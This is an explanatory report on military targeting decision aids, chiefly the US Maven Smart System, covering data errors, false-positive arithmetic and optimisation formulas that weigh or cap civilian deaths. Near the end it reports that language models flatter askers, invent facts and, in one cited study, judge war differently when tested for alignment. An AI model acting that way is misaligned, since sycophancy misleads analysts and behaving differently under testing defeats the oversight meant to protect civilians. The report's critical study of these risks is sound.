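# Decision aids and optimisation tools in military targeting: how civilians are put at risk while humans still decide

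## What are targeting decision aids, and what do they do before a strike?

Targeting decision aids are computer programs that help armed forces choose what to attack and how. One program picks out vehicles in drone video, another matches a list of targets to the available aircraft and bombs, and another forecasts how many civilians a given bomb would kill. A person then decides whether to attack. Legal and policy texts call decision aids that run on artificial intelligence "AI decision support systems" (AI-DSS). *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, covers decision aids more broadly, including much older software. Optimisation tools are decision aids that search for the best ranking, schedule or match of weapons to targets, given an objective and some limits.

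Unlike a decision aid, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) explain in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a misidentification by an autonomous weapon can lead immediately to an attack, while one by a decision aid causes harm only if people act on it. Civilian deaths that involve a decision aid therefore also involve somebody's approval, which raises the question of how people come to give it.

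Diplomats have spent years discussing autonomous weapons but much less time on decision aids. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) consider this the wrong priority because the tools that shape decisions earlier may matter more. They also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software helps.

### One target, from record to strike

Armed forces call the whole process the targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals; finding targets, listing them and choosing the means of attack; carrying out the attack; and assessing the result. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the planning into more phases, separating the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis and the commander's decision. In practice, staffs run several phases at once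 and often go back a step. They also distinguish a deliberate target, which they choose and review in advance, from a dynamic target, which forces find and attack while operations are under way.

*Targeting* (2018), a set of slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, includes a sample record for a headquarters as a deliberate target. In a few lines, it lists a target number, a weapon (the Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb), a desired effect ("neutralize"), the kinds of intelligence behind it (human sources and intercepted signals), a collateral damage entry and a restriction to night attack. The stated purpose is to weaken the enemy's command and so its capacity to attack civilians in Tripoli.

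That headquarters is a target only because a commander first decided that damaging the enemy's command system was worth doing. Software plays a modest part at this stage, mostly simulating and comparing possible courses of action. It matters far more once analysts begin assembling the intelligence. Image-detection programs mark objects in satellite pictures and drone video, and data-fusion programs combine those marks with radar tracks, intercepts and written reports on one map. Analysts enter their conclusions in a target database, the authoritative record of places and their military function, and staff draw their target lists from it.

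*Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*, an article for field-artillery officers, describes five steps for turning database entries into a list of targets: nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. Vetting checks the intelligence, such as whether a building really is a headquarters and is at the given coordinates. Validation checks the reasons for attacking it, including whether the attack would serve the commander's goals and be lawful. In parallel, staff keep restricted lists of places that forces may not attack, or may attack only under certain conditions. Software can instantly compare a proposed target with those lists and rank hundreds of candidates by priority, but it cannot catch a school that nobody has entered as a school. In US practice, staff from different parts of the force also meet in a joint targeting coordination board, whose duties the Joint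 Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out.

A military lawyer advises on the proposed attack, mainly by applying three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Precautions are the feasible steps they must take beforehand to check the target and spare civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A decision aid can supply facts and estimates for this review, but in the ICRC's view a person must still make the legal judgement.

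Planners then choose a weapon, a step they call weaponeering, and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the civilian deaths and damage that the attack will cause. Software has long done such calculations. The ISMLLW slides show the estimate as a series of levels, with a radius that shrinks from 500 metres at level 1 to 20 metres at level 4. Level 5 is an estimate of casualties. The specimen headquarters is a level 5 case, and its entry reads "D:250, N:12". The slides do not explain the letters, but the same record has a night-only restriction, so they probably mean 250 casualties by day and 12 by night. If so, the forecast for the same bomb on the same building is about twenty times higher by day, only because of an assumption about who is there at what hour. A more precise blast calculation would not correct an error in that assumption.

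The file then goes to a commander with the authority to approve the strike. The commander usually sees a summary of other people's work and of software output, and may have a long queue of such files. Automation bias, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, becomes dangerous at this stage. The commander may follow wrong advice or miss something the system did not flag. According to the ICRC, the risk is greatest when the output fits what the user already expected.

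After approval, planners assign an aircraft or missile unit and a time. Software can compare the available options, plan routes and relay live video to the people carrying out the attack, who may be the last people able to notice that something is wrong. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage from new images and reports, and they may recommend a second strike. In Blanchard and Bruun's summary, this final phase is about whether the attack was effective. An attack can be judged effective even if the building it destroyed should never have been a target.

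For a dynamic target, the same work may have to be done in minutes rather than the days available for a deliberate target. Doctrine condenses it into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). The ICRC notes a trend towards giving decision aids to lower-level units for this kind of targeting.

### Describing, predicting, recommending

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of decision aids: describing what is there, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. In an example from the ICRC, a description would be "This vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle". Software that predicts and recommends might instead report, with 85% confidence, that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, and that the best response is long-range artillery. Both reports may use the same sensor data, but the second also contains assumptions, hidden from the user, about whose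 vehicle it is, what its crew intends and what counts as "best".

| Kind of tool | Typical input | Typical output | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detection | Satellite pictures, drone video | Boxes around objects, with labels such as "vehicle" | Describes |
| Data fusion | Imagery, radar, intercepts, reports | One map of places, forces and movements | Describes |
| Scoring of people | Communications, location and contact data | A rating of how likely someone is to be a fighter | Predicts |
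| Collateral damage estimation | Weapon, aim point, buildings, people nearby | Expected civilian deaths and damage | Predicts |
| Ranking and weapon matching | Targets, available weapons, distance, fuel | An ordered list of targets or strike options | Recommends |
| Language models | Reports, detections, users' questions | Summaries, draft briefings, suggested targets or plans | Any of these |

Scoring people fits the label "prediction" least well, because the software uses traces such as phone records to infer whether someone belongs to an armed group, and doesn't forecast anything. The best-known case is Israel's Lavender, reportedly used in Gaza. Nadibaidze and colleagues review it alongside Gospel, which reportedly proposed buildings as targets.

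The tools also differ in how they reach an answer. Traditional decision aids follow rules written by programmers, and the same input always gives the same output. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Anyone who doubts the result can check the formula. Machine-learning systems build their own rules from examples. To recognise a missile, such a system measures how closely an object resembles the things that people labelled "missile" in its training data. Learning from examples makes these systems useful for material like video, where nobody could write the rules by hand, but it also makes their failures harder to foresee and harder for the officer using them to spot.

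### Why armed forces want them

Targeting decision aids are appealing largely because militaries collect more material than people can review. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, also says his people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

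Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave fatigue as an original motive for these tools, saying that staff who stare at a screen for 16 hours lose concentration and miss things (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). The concern is fair, and the older way of working also killed civilians by mistake.

Decision aids could also speed up targeting. Holland Michel cites estimates that the time needed to search for, recognise and analyse a target could shrink from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the best-regarded targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

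In Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of the places hit was a school in Minab. Officials counted more than 2,000 targets struck in the first 96 hours (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley put the total at 13,000 in 38 days (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), an average of about 340 a day. Software does not account for all of this pace, since the number of aircraft and missiles also matters.

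All of these numbers measure output. CSIS asserts that the software can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence covers only pace and staff numbers, not how many of the targets were the right ones. A boast from the industry gives some idea of how much time this pace could leave for checking. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, said that planning for the 1,000 or so targets of the 2003 Iraq war had taken 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had done the same work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Taken literally, that is five minutes per target, assuming twelve-hour days without a break. Other people presumably looked at those targets too, and Sankar was selling a product, so the figure is best treated as a sign of what he thinks buyers want.

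There is also a humanitarian argument for these tools. The law obliges commanders to assess the information available to them, and software that brings together more of it could reveal a clinic that a tired analyst would have missed. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools may help in this way. It also points out that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way to avoid civilian casualties, and a tool bought for speed works against this.

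### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting and command platform, and more is publicly known about it than about any other decision aid. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 for the narrower task of finding objects in drone footage with AI. Analysts were then searching the footage frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment, according to an April 2026 Newsmax explainer. Google, an early partner, let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018. Palantir took over as the main industry partner and built the platform. "Maven" is the wider programme, which includes separate image-detection work, and the Smart System is the software in which users see the results.

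The algorithms were poor at detecting objects at first. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, said that Microsoft, one of the companies making the algorithms, found finer categories too hard and settled for people and vehicles. An object might occupy as few as three pixels. The military had hoped to tell men, women and children apart, so a label reading "person" did little to help protect civilians. Manson stresses that these early results don't show how the algorithms perform today. They improved markedly after 2022, when the United States was helping Ukraine find Russian equipment. In one case, the Americans told Ukrainian forces about what they had identified as a mobile missile launcher, and the Ukrainians hit it 18 minutes later.

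By then the system did much more than detect objects. It now combines many sources on a single map (179 at the command responsible for the Middle East in 2024, by Manson's count). A yellow box marks each object the image-detection models find. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detection and turns it into a target with a few clicks. A recommendation algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface.

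Stanley complained that, under the old arrangement, people had to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. But some of those handovers also gave another person a chance to look at the target. The ICRC warns in general terms that when one tool combines several analyses that people used to do separately, the user may be left to decide only whether to trust the tool.

Maven has grown quickly. The Pentagon signed a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir in May 2024 and a year later raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. Harper reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that the system is in every US regional command. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its units, including reserves.

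On 9 March 2026, nine days into the Iran campaign, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the department's five-year plan. *Palantir Technologies* (Prior, 2026), an article for investors, reported in October that Maven had become one. The Pentagon has asked for more than $1.5 billion for 2027 to widen access to Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (2026).

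Feinberg wrote that the change would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability, which suggests that he saw room for improvement in a system already used in war. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, said that without a formal programme there had been no formalised training either, although individual services had run classes. She also thinks that Maven spread so fast because it had so little structure. In the same article, a former senior defence official distinguished between a platform that proposes targets for people to review and one from which the military runs its targeting directly, and wondered which Maven would become.

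Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest component. They let staff question the system in ordinary English, and a former technology chief of the programme told Manson that they can go through thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An anonymous official in her book credits them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image detection. No public test supports either figure. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, the BBC's sources said the models help identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. If the commander reads only that page, anything the model leaves out will not inform the decision.

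Until 2026 the model inside Maven was Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, but on their face they did not rule out using it to help a person choose targets. The company refused to drop the terms, and in February the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

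Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. The BBC's sources said that Claude was built into Maven and that the Pentagon was still using Claude in operations against Iran in the last days before its statement of 5 October, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a report carried by MyJoyOnline.

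## How do data and classification errors put civilians on a target list?

Maven depends on a target database, on detections in images and on reports that people write, regardless of which language model it uses. A mistake in any of these can lead to a target nomination. Nominating a target means claiming both that something is at a certain place and that it is a military target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses of software with separate problems. The distinction matters for civilians because a program can detect a building accurately in an image and still be wrong about its military role, since it may have no information about who uses the building.

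### Outdated records

An entry in a target database reflects what analysts knew about a place on some past date. Armies move out of buildings, owners divide compounds and new tenants arrive. If nobody corrects the entry, a strike can kill civilians even when every later step goes as planned. The coordinates match, the satellite picture shows a building of the right size, and the missile hits it. Better object recognition does not prevent this error, because the building is still at the recorded location and the outdated information is about who uses it. Sources briefed on preliminary findings blamed outdated intelligence of this kind for the strike in Minab.

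Comparing images over time can help. Shelby Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite pictures for the US government, calls automated change detection a mature technology in *Sensing the Threat* (2026). The software keeps a baseline for an area and flags departures from it, such as new construction or unusual traffic. NGA's models also use images of one location over time to infer what people are doing there, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for ‘always-on’ intelligence* (2026). A new playground inside a listed barracks could therefore prompt a review.

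But the baseline image has to predate the change, so a program that compares this month's picture with last month's will miss a school that opened ten years ago. Somebody also has to connect the alert to the entry in the target database and find time to correct it. Some changes, such as a clinic taking over an office floor, aren't visible from above. Pierson gives no error rates for change detection and is arguing for faster adoption, so "mature" is an insider's judgement.

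### Labels that stand in for something else

A photograph can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so software that scores people relies on data such as whom they call, which group chats they join and how often they change phones. It rates everyone by how closely they resemble people whom intelligence officers already consider members, so contact with members becomes a proxy for membership.

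Proxies like this fail in fairly predictable ways. Fighters phone their brothers, doctors and the municipal water office. A journalist may be in touch with more commanders than most fighters are. A man who gives his old phone to a cousin also passes on its history.

Testing can also miss the errors a proxy causes if the test relies on the same proxy. Suppose the officers who labelled the training records counted civil-defence workers as members of an armed group. The program will then mark civil-defence workers, and an evaluation that uses the same officers' labels will count each of them as a correct identification. Journalists reported an error rate of about 10% for Israel's Lavender system, but any such figure depends on what the checkers accepted as proof of membership.

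### Why rare targets produce so many false positives

Even with perfect labels, a system that looks for a small group in a large population will mark many people outside that group. Suppose a million people live in a territory and 2% of them, or 20,000, are fighters. If a system finds 90% of the fighters and correctly clears 95% of the civilians, it will mark 18,000 fighters and 49,000 of the 980,000 civilians. Those civilians are false positives. The system's precision, the share of people on the list who are fighters, is only about 27%.

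In general, let p be the share of fighters in the population, s the share of fighters that the system finds, and f the share of civilians that it wrongly marks. Then:

precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is small, improving s raises precision only slightly. A system that found every fighter but still marked 5% of civilians would have a precision of 29%. Reducing f helps much more. Lowering it to 1% would cut the false positives to 9,800 and raise precision to 65%, although about one in three people on the list would still be a civilian.

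A system can have high overall accuracy even when most of the people it marks are marked wrongly. The system with 27% precision classifies 94.9% of the population correctly, and a program that marked nobody would be right about 98%.

The same arithmetic explains why Pentagon planners argue that a force can tolerate weaker algorithms at sea, in an area that civilian ships have had time to leave. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes hearing this argument from them in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026), an interview with Jon Bateman. If 90 of every 100 remaining vessels are hostile, a system that finds 90% of hostile vessels and clears 95% of civilian ones has a precision above 99%. But this result depends on the civilians having left, and Manson doubts that conditions in war will be so convenient. It also can't be used to predict how the system would perform in a city.

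Armed forces could fairly reply that no sensible staff would attack people based on one score. A second test with the same error rates, run on the 67,000 people, would leave 16,200 fighters and 2,450 civilians, a precision of 87%. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. An analyst who checks a score against the same phone records will tend to repeat its errors.

Searches of very large collections have the same weakness. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has offered its services to Ukraine, says it holds 2 billion images from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider the system's reliability unclear. If one comparison in a million produced a false match, a search of those images would return 2,000 false matches.

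### What happens when commanders want more targets

Someone has to choose a scoring system's threshold, the score above which a person or object goes on the list. The table below shows what happens when users move the threshold of the better system from the earlier example, the one that finds 90% of fighters and clears 99% of civilians. It assumes that the scores of fighters and civilians follow bell curves of equal width whose centres lie 3.6 standard deviations apart.

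| Threshold | Share of fighters found | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 14,000 | 980 | 93% |
| Middle | 90% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| Loose | 97.5% | 19,500 | 49,000 | 28% |

A commander who moves from the middle threshold to the loose one adds about 40,700 names to the list. About 1,500 of them belong to fighters and the rest to civilians, or about 26 civilians for every additional fighter. A staff that works down a ranked list from the top also adds more civilians per fighter as it goes, because the lower names are less likely to belong to fighters.

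Precision can also fall when the threshold doesn't change. If half the fighters die or leave, the middle setting lists 9,000 fighters and the same 9,800 civilians, so precision drops from 65% to 48%. This alone may make a system that did well in the first week of a campaign do badly in the tenth.

Modern forces can work through long target lists. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book about Project Maven, cites an NGA official's estimate that language models allow the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. The Army wants units to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). Those decisions include dismissing targets, so the aim is not 1,000 strikes an hour, but a unit can reach that pace only if it receives candidates at the same rate. Working at either pace could tempt a force to lower its threshold for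 listing a target, though neither figure shows that any force has done so.

A commander who demands "90% confidence" cannot assume that the target list will be free of errors, because the confidence score comes from the same model as the classification and can be just as wrong. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting program was about 25% accurate in real conditions in 2021, although its stated confidence was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the case, blamed the use of the wrong training data.

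The right threshold depends on what the software is looking for. When it searches for civilians near an aim point, a low threshold makes sense because a miss may lead to a death, while a false alarm only requires a second look. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a US drone strike. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the man in under a second.

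### From test images to a war

Suppose developers test the original system, which flags 90% of fighters and leaves 95% of civilians unflagged, on 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 95% in the test. In the population of a million, the same system's precision is 27%, because fighters make up a much smaller share of that population than of the test group. A test result can predict errors in use only if the mix of cases is similar or someone corrects for the difference.

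A model's performance can also drop quickly when conditions differ from those in its training data, even if a person would think the difference irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and describes a less obvious way it can arise. Suppose developers train a model on landscapes from all over the world but check it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to do better in the check, they fit it a little more closely to Europe, and it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing.

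Similarly, Manson told The Wire China that Maven algorithms which had become good enough in the desert failed in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, which made them useless for judging whether an attack had worked. Engineers collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and the companies retrained the algorithms. Their scores recovered, but this took time, and Manson points out that armed forces want speed most in a war's opening days.

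The labels in the test data may be wrong too. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the pictures in frustration. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone, but Manson says problems remain.

Published accuracy results for Maven vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into combat trials in the Middle East. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, cites Manson's book as saying that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The footage differed, and neither source explains how the testers counted errors.

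| Place and time | Published result for Maven's object recognition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | About 80% correct | Trajectory Magazine |
| Somalia, first deployment | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10–30% | The Wire China |
| Tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024 | About 60%, and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility | Military Times |

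Human analysts scored 84% in the 2024 comparison. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* notes that they worked with the 18th Airborne Corps and that the training data was skewed towards deserts. The software was already in operational use by then. A US Central Command official said its algorithms had just helped to narrow down targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to a Bloomberg feature excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024).

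A single accuracy figure of 60% is a poor measure of the danger to civilians, because the other 40% could be tanks that the program missed or tractors that it mistook for tanks, and only the second kind of error puts a farmer at risk. The number of false detections is more informative. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after it arrived in Ukraine, which comes to 4,000 for an area of 20 by 20 kilometres. Analysts presumably discard most of them at a glance, but the scale is still daunting, since NGA's models had made billions of detections by November 2025, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*.

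Newer public information mostly covers procedures and goals. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven's accuracy as high. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has set formal criteria for evaluating models and accredited two, one of which is Maven's. Automated mapping is related to targeting but tolerates more error. For that task, NGA wants suppliers to reach at least 90% accuracy and ideally 99% for some uses, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*, but these figures are requirements and not yet results.

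Today's models are very probably better than those in the 2024 tests. Pierson notes that foundation models, which learn from very broad data, need fewer hand-labelled examples and work better with unfamiliar sensors and surroundings. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that an algorithm could now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy on Chinese vessels was still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data.

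Using a targeting system in war does not necessarily reveal how often it is wrong. If a force records a dead man as a fighter because the system had marked him as one, each mistake counts as a correct identification and makes the system look more accurate.

### Camouflage, decoys and disguise

Enemies study classification software and adapt to it. Pierson warns that they modify their equipment and practise deception, so models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly go out of date. This problem affects targeting more than general analysis because targeting needs finer labels. Targeting staff may need to know whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-90, while an analyst may only need to know that it is a tank.

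Camouflage mainly causes targeting systems to overlook real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Disguise and decoys put civilians in more danger than camouflage does. For example, a convincing dummy launcher beside a block of flats can draw a missile strike.

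Retraining a detector to find disguised weapons can also lead it to flag civilians. Suppose one lorry in 1,000 hides a rocket launcher. If the retrained detector catches every launcher but also flags 1% of ordinary lorries, it will flag about ten civilian lorries for each one that hides a launcher. Pierson complains that the Pentagon's approval process freezes models while opponents adapt, and in Ukraine the companies retrained algorithms overnight. But releasing a new version quickly leaves less time to count its false positives.

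### Language models

Language models add different errors because they produce statements. They sometimes invent facts, which engineers call hallucination. Manson also mentions their tendency to agree with the person asking, which is a problem when an analyst asks "Which of these buildings is the headquarters?", because the question implies that one of them is. A summary may drop the word "unconfirmed" from an informant's report, and a hurried reader may mistake two summaries of the same report for two sources. A second analyst can often spot a wrong box on a picture at a glance, but somebody has to check the original documents to find errors like these.

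Military Times reports that the model inside Maven ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. If that is right, a fluently written justification could make a ten-year-old database entry look like a new finding.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested publicly available models in simulated conflicts. Every model selected some civilian targets and regularly selected dual-use ones, which serve both civilian and military purposes. The choice of model predicted the risk much better than the region of the conflict did. This is encouraging because armed forces can compare models and reject the worst. The results show that such failures happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often they would happen inside Maven, because the tests used off-the-shelf models in simulations and models have changed a great deal since.

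*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites the models' poor reasoning as a reason for caution. They now reason far better, but good reasoning from a false record still leads to the wrong building. Manson mentions that users can have a model check its own answer before giving it. This may catch a contradiction, but it cannot supply a fact missing from the files. A model set up to search open sources as well might find the school's website.

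Language models may be harder to test for such uses than image detectors because, unlike detectors, they may react to being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found this effect, if its title is a fair summary, in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its designers intend. If so, a model that rejects civilian targets in an evaluation might be less careful in an operations room.

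## What do optimisation tools maximise, and how can that raise civilian harm?

Once staff have a target list, they have to decide which targets to attack and with which weapons. Optimisation tools search for the plan that scores highest under a formula somebody has written. If the formula leaves out civilians, the software can work as designed and still produce a plan that kills many of them.

### The textbook problem

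Operations researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s under the name weapon–target assignment. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard version. Planners assign each target j a value Vⱼ. The force has Wᵢ weapons of type i, and one weapon of that type has a chance pᵢⱼ of destroying target j. The software chooses xᵢⱼ, the number of weapons of type i to send against target j, so that the expected value of the surviving targets is as small as possible:

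minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every weapon type i, where every xᵢⱼ is a whole number of zero or more

The product is the chance that target j survives all the weapons sent against it, assuming that one weapon's success doesn't affect another's. The limit stops the software from using more weapons than the force has.

Suppose a force has three identical missiles, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target, and two targets worth 10 and 6 points. The first missile sent to the more valuable target destroys 7 points on average. A second one there would add only 2.1, because the target has just a 30% chance of still standing, while a missile sent to the other target would add 4.2. The best plan sends two missiles to the first target and one to the second, which destroys 13.3 of the 16 points on average. This case is easy to solve by hand, but the number of possible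 plans grows quickly as weapons and targets are added. The 2003 algorithms found nearly optimal plans for 200 weapons and 200 targets within a few seconds.

The formula does not account for the people near a target. Leaving a weapon unused never improves the score, because an extra weapon can only reduce a target's chance of survival. The formula also does not correct for outdated records, because pᵢⱼ is the chance of destroying whatever stands at the coordinates.

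Researchers have refined these tools in many ways. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) includes the cost of the weapons, a spending limit and a minimum chance of destroying particular targets. Such a minimum can increase the danger to people nearby. In the missile example, requiring a 95% chance of destruction means firing three missiles instead of one, since two reach only 91%.

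Some researchers claim benefits for civilians that their formulas do not support. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026) write in the introduction to *Distributed Marginal Return* that advanced assignment algorithms minimise collateral damage, but their formula contains only the surviving value of the targets and the cost of the weapons. Their algorithm might spare civilians by using fewer weapons, but only as a side effect. Much of this research concerns missile defence, where the targets are incoming missiles and shooting them down protects people. Leaving civilian harm out of the formula matters far more when a force applies it to buildings in a city.

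### Civilian deaths as a cost or a cap

Expected harm to civilians affects a tool's results only if somebody includes it in the calculation. One way is to subtract points for each expected civilian death. Another is to rule out any strike whose expected civilian deaths exceed a limit. Neither technique is new. *A targeting model that minimizes collateral damage* (Grotte, 1978) combines them by minimising total damage to nonmilitary facilities while also limiting the damage to each one. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) describes an algorithm that looks for the plan that achieves the required effects with the least collateral damage and the least excess force.

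Which people die can depend on whether a tool counts civilian harm against a strike's military value or sets a limit on that harm. Suppose a force can carry out only three of these five invented strikes. Each strike's military value already accounts for the chance that it fails.

| Strike | Expected military value | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 12 |
| B | 31 | 5 |
| C | 28 | 4 |
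| D | 26 | 1 |
| E | 22 | 0 |

An optimisation tool would choose as follows under different rules:

| Rule | Strikes chosen | Total military value | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians left out | A, B, C | 119 | 21 |
| Cost of 2 points per death | A, D, E | 108 | 13 |
| Cost of 5 points per death | C, D, E | 76 | 5 |
| Cap of 5 deaths per strike | B, C, D | 85 | 10 |
| Cap of 5 deaths and cost of 2 points | B, D, E | 79 | 6 |

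At 2 points per death, the tool keeps strike A, because its military value of 60 points outweighs the penalty of 24. If the penalty is raised, anyone who wants A to go ahead only has to argue for a higher military value. The cap excludes A whatever its value, but deaths within the cap don't lower a strike's score. The tool therefore selects B, which scores 9 points more than E, although B would kill about five people and E nobody. Using a cap and a penalty together avoids both problems, but planners still have to decide how many points to deduct per death. A cap per strike also doesn't limit total deaths, so a hundred strikes at the cap would kill about 500 people.

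A similar choice arises for a single bomb. Dillenburger (2012), in *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes*, a dissertation by a US Air Force major, simulated a target with 20 civilian objects around it and searched for the best aim point. When he gave destruction of the target three times the weight of civilian damage, the best aim point was about 3 metres from the target, with a 69% chance of destroying it and an average of 1.41 civilian objects destroyed. When he kept the same bomb and buildings but minimised civilian damage while keeping a 50% chance of success, the aim point moved to about 8 metres away and the expected civilian damage fell to 1.04 objects.

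### Why selection favours underestimates

A cap applies to estimated deaths, and estimates contain errors. Even if estimates are too high as often as too low across all proposed strikes, underestimates will be more common than overestimates among the approved ones, because a strike is more likely to pass the cap when its deaths are underestimated.

Suppose the cap is 5 expected deaths per strike and staff consider 100 strikes. Fifty would kill 2 people each, and the other fifty would kill 10 each. Staff approve 45 of the low-harm strikes and 10 high-harm strikes whose harm they underestimated. The 55 approved strikes kill 190 people, an average of about 3.5 per strike, which is below the cap.

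Now suppose commanders want more targets, and staff find 200 high-harm candidates instead of 50 but no more low-harm ones. The estimates are as accurate as before, so one in five high-harm strikes still passes, or 40 in total. The 85 approved strikes kill 490 people, an average of about 5.8. That is above the cap, although the commander sees an estimate of 5 or less for every approved strike. A force could therefore keep the same software, staff and rule throughout a campaign and still see deaths per strike rise as the easier targets run out.

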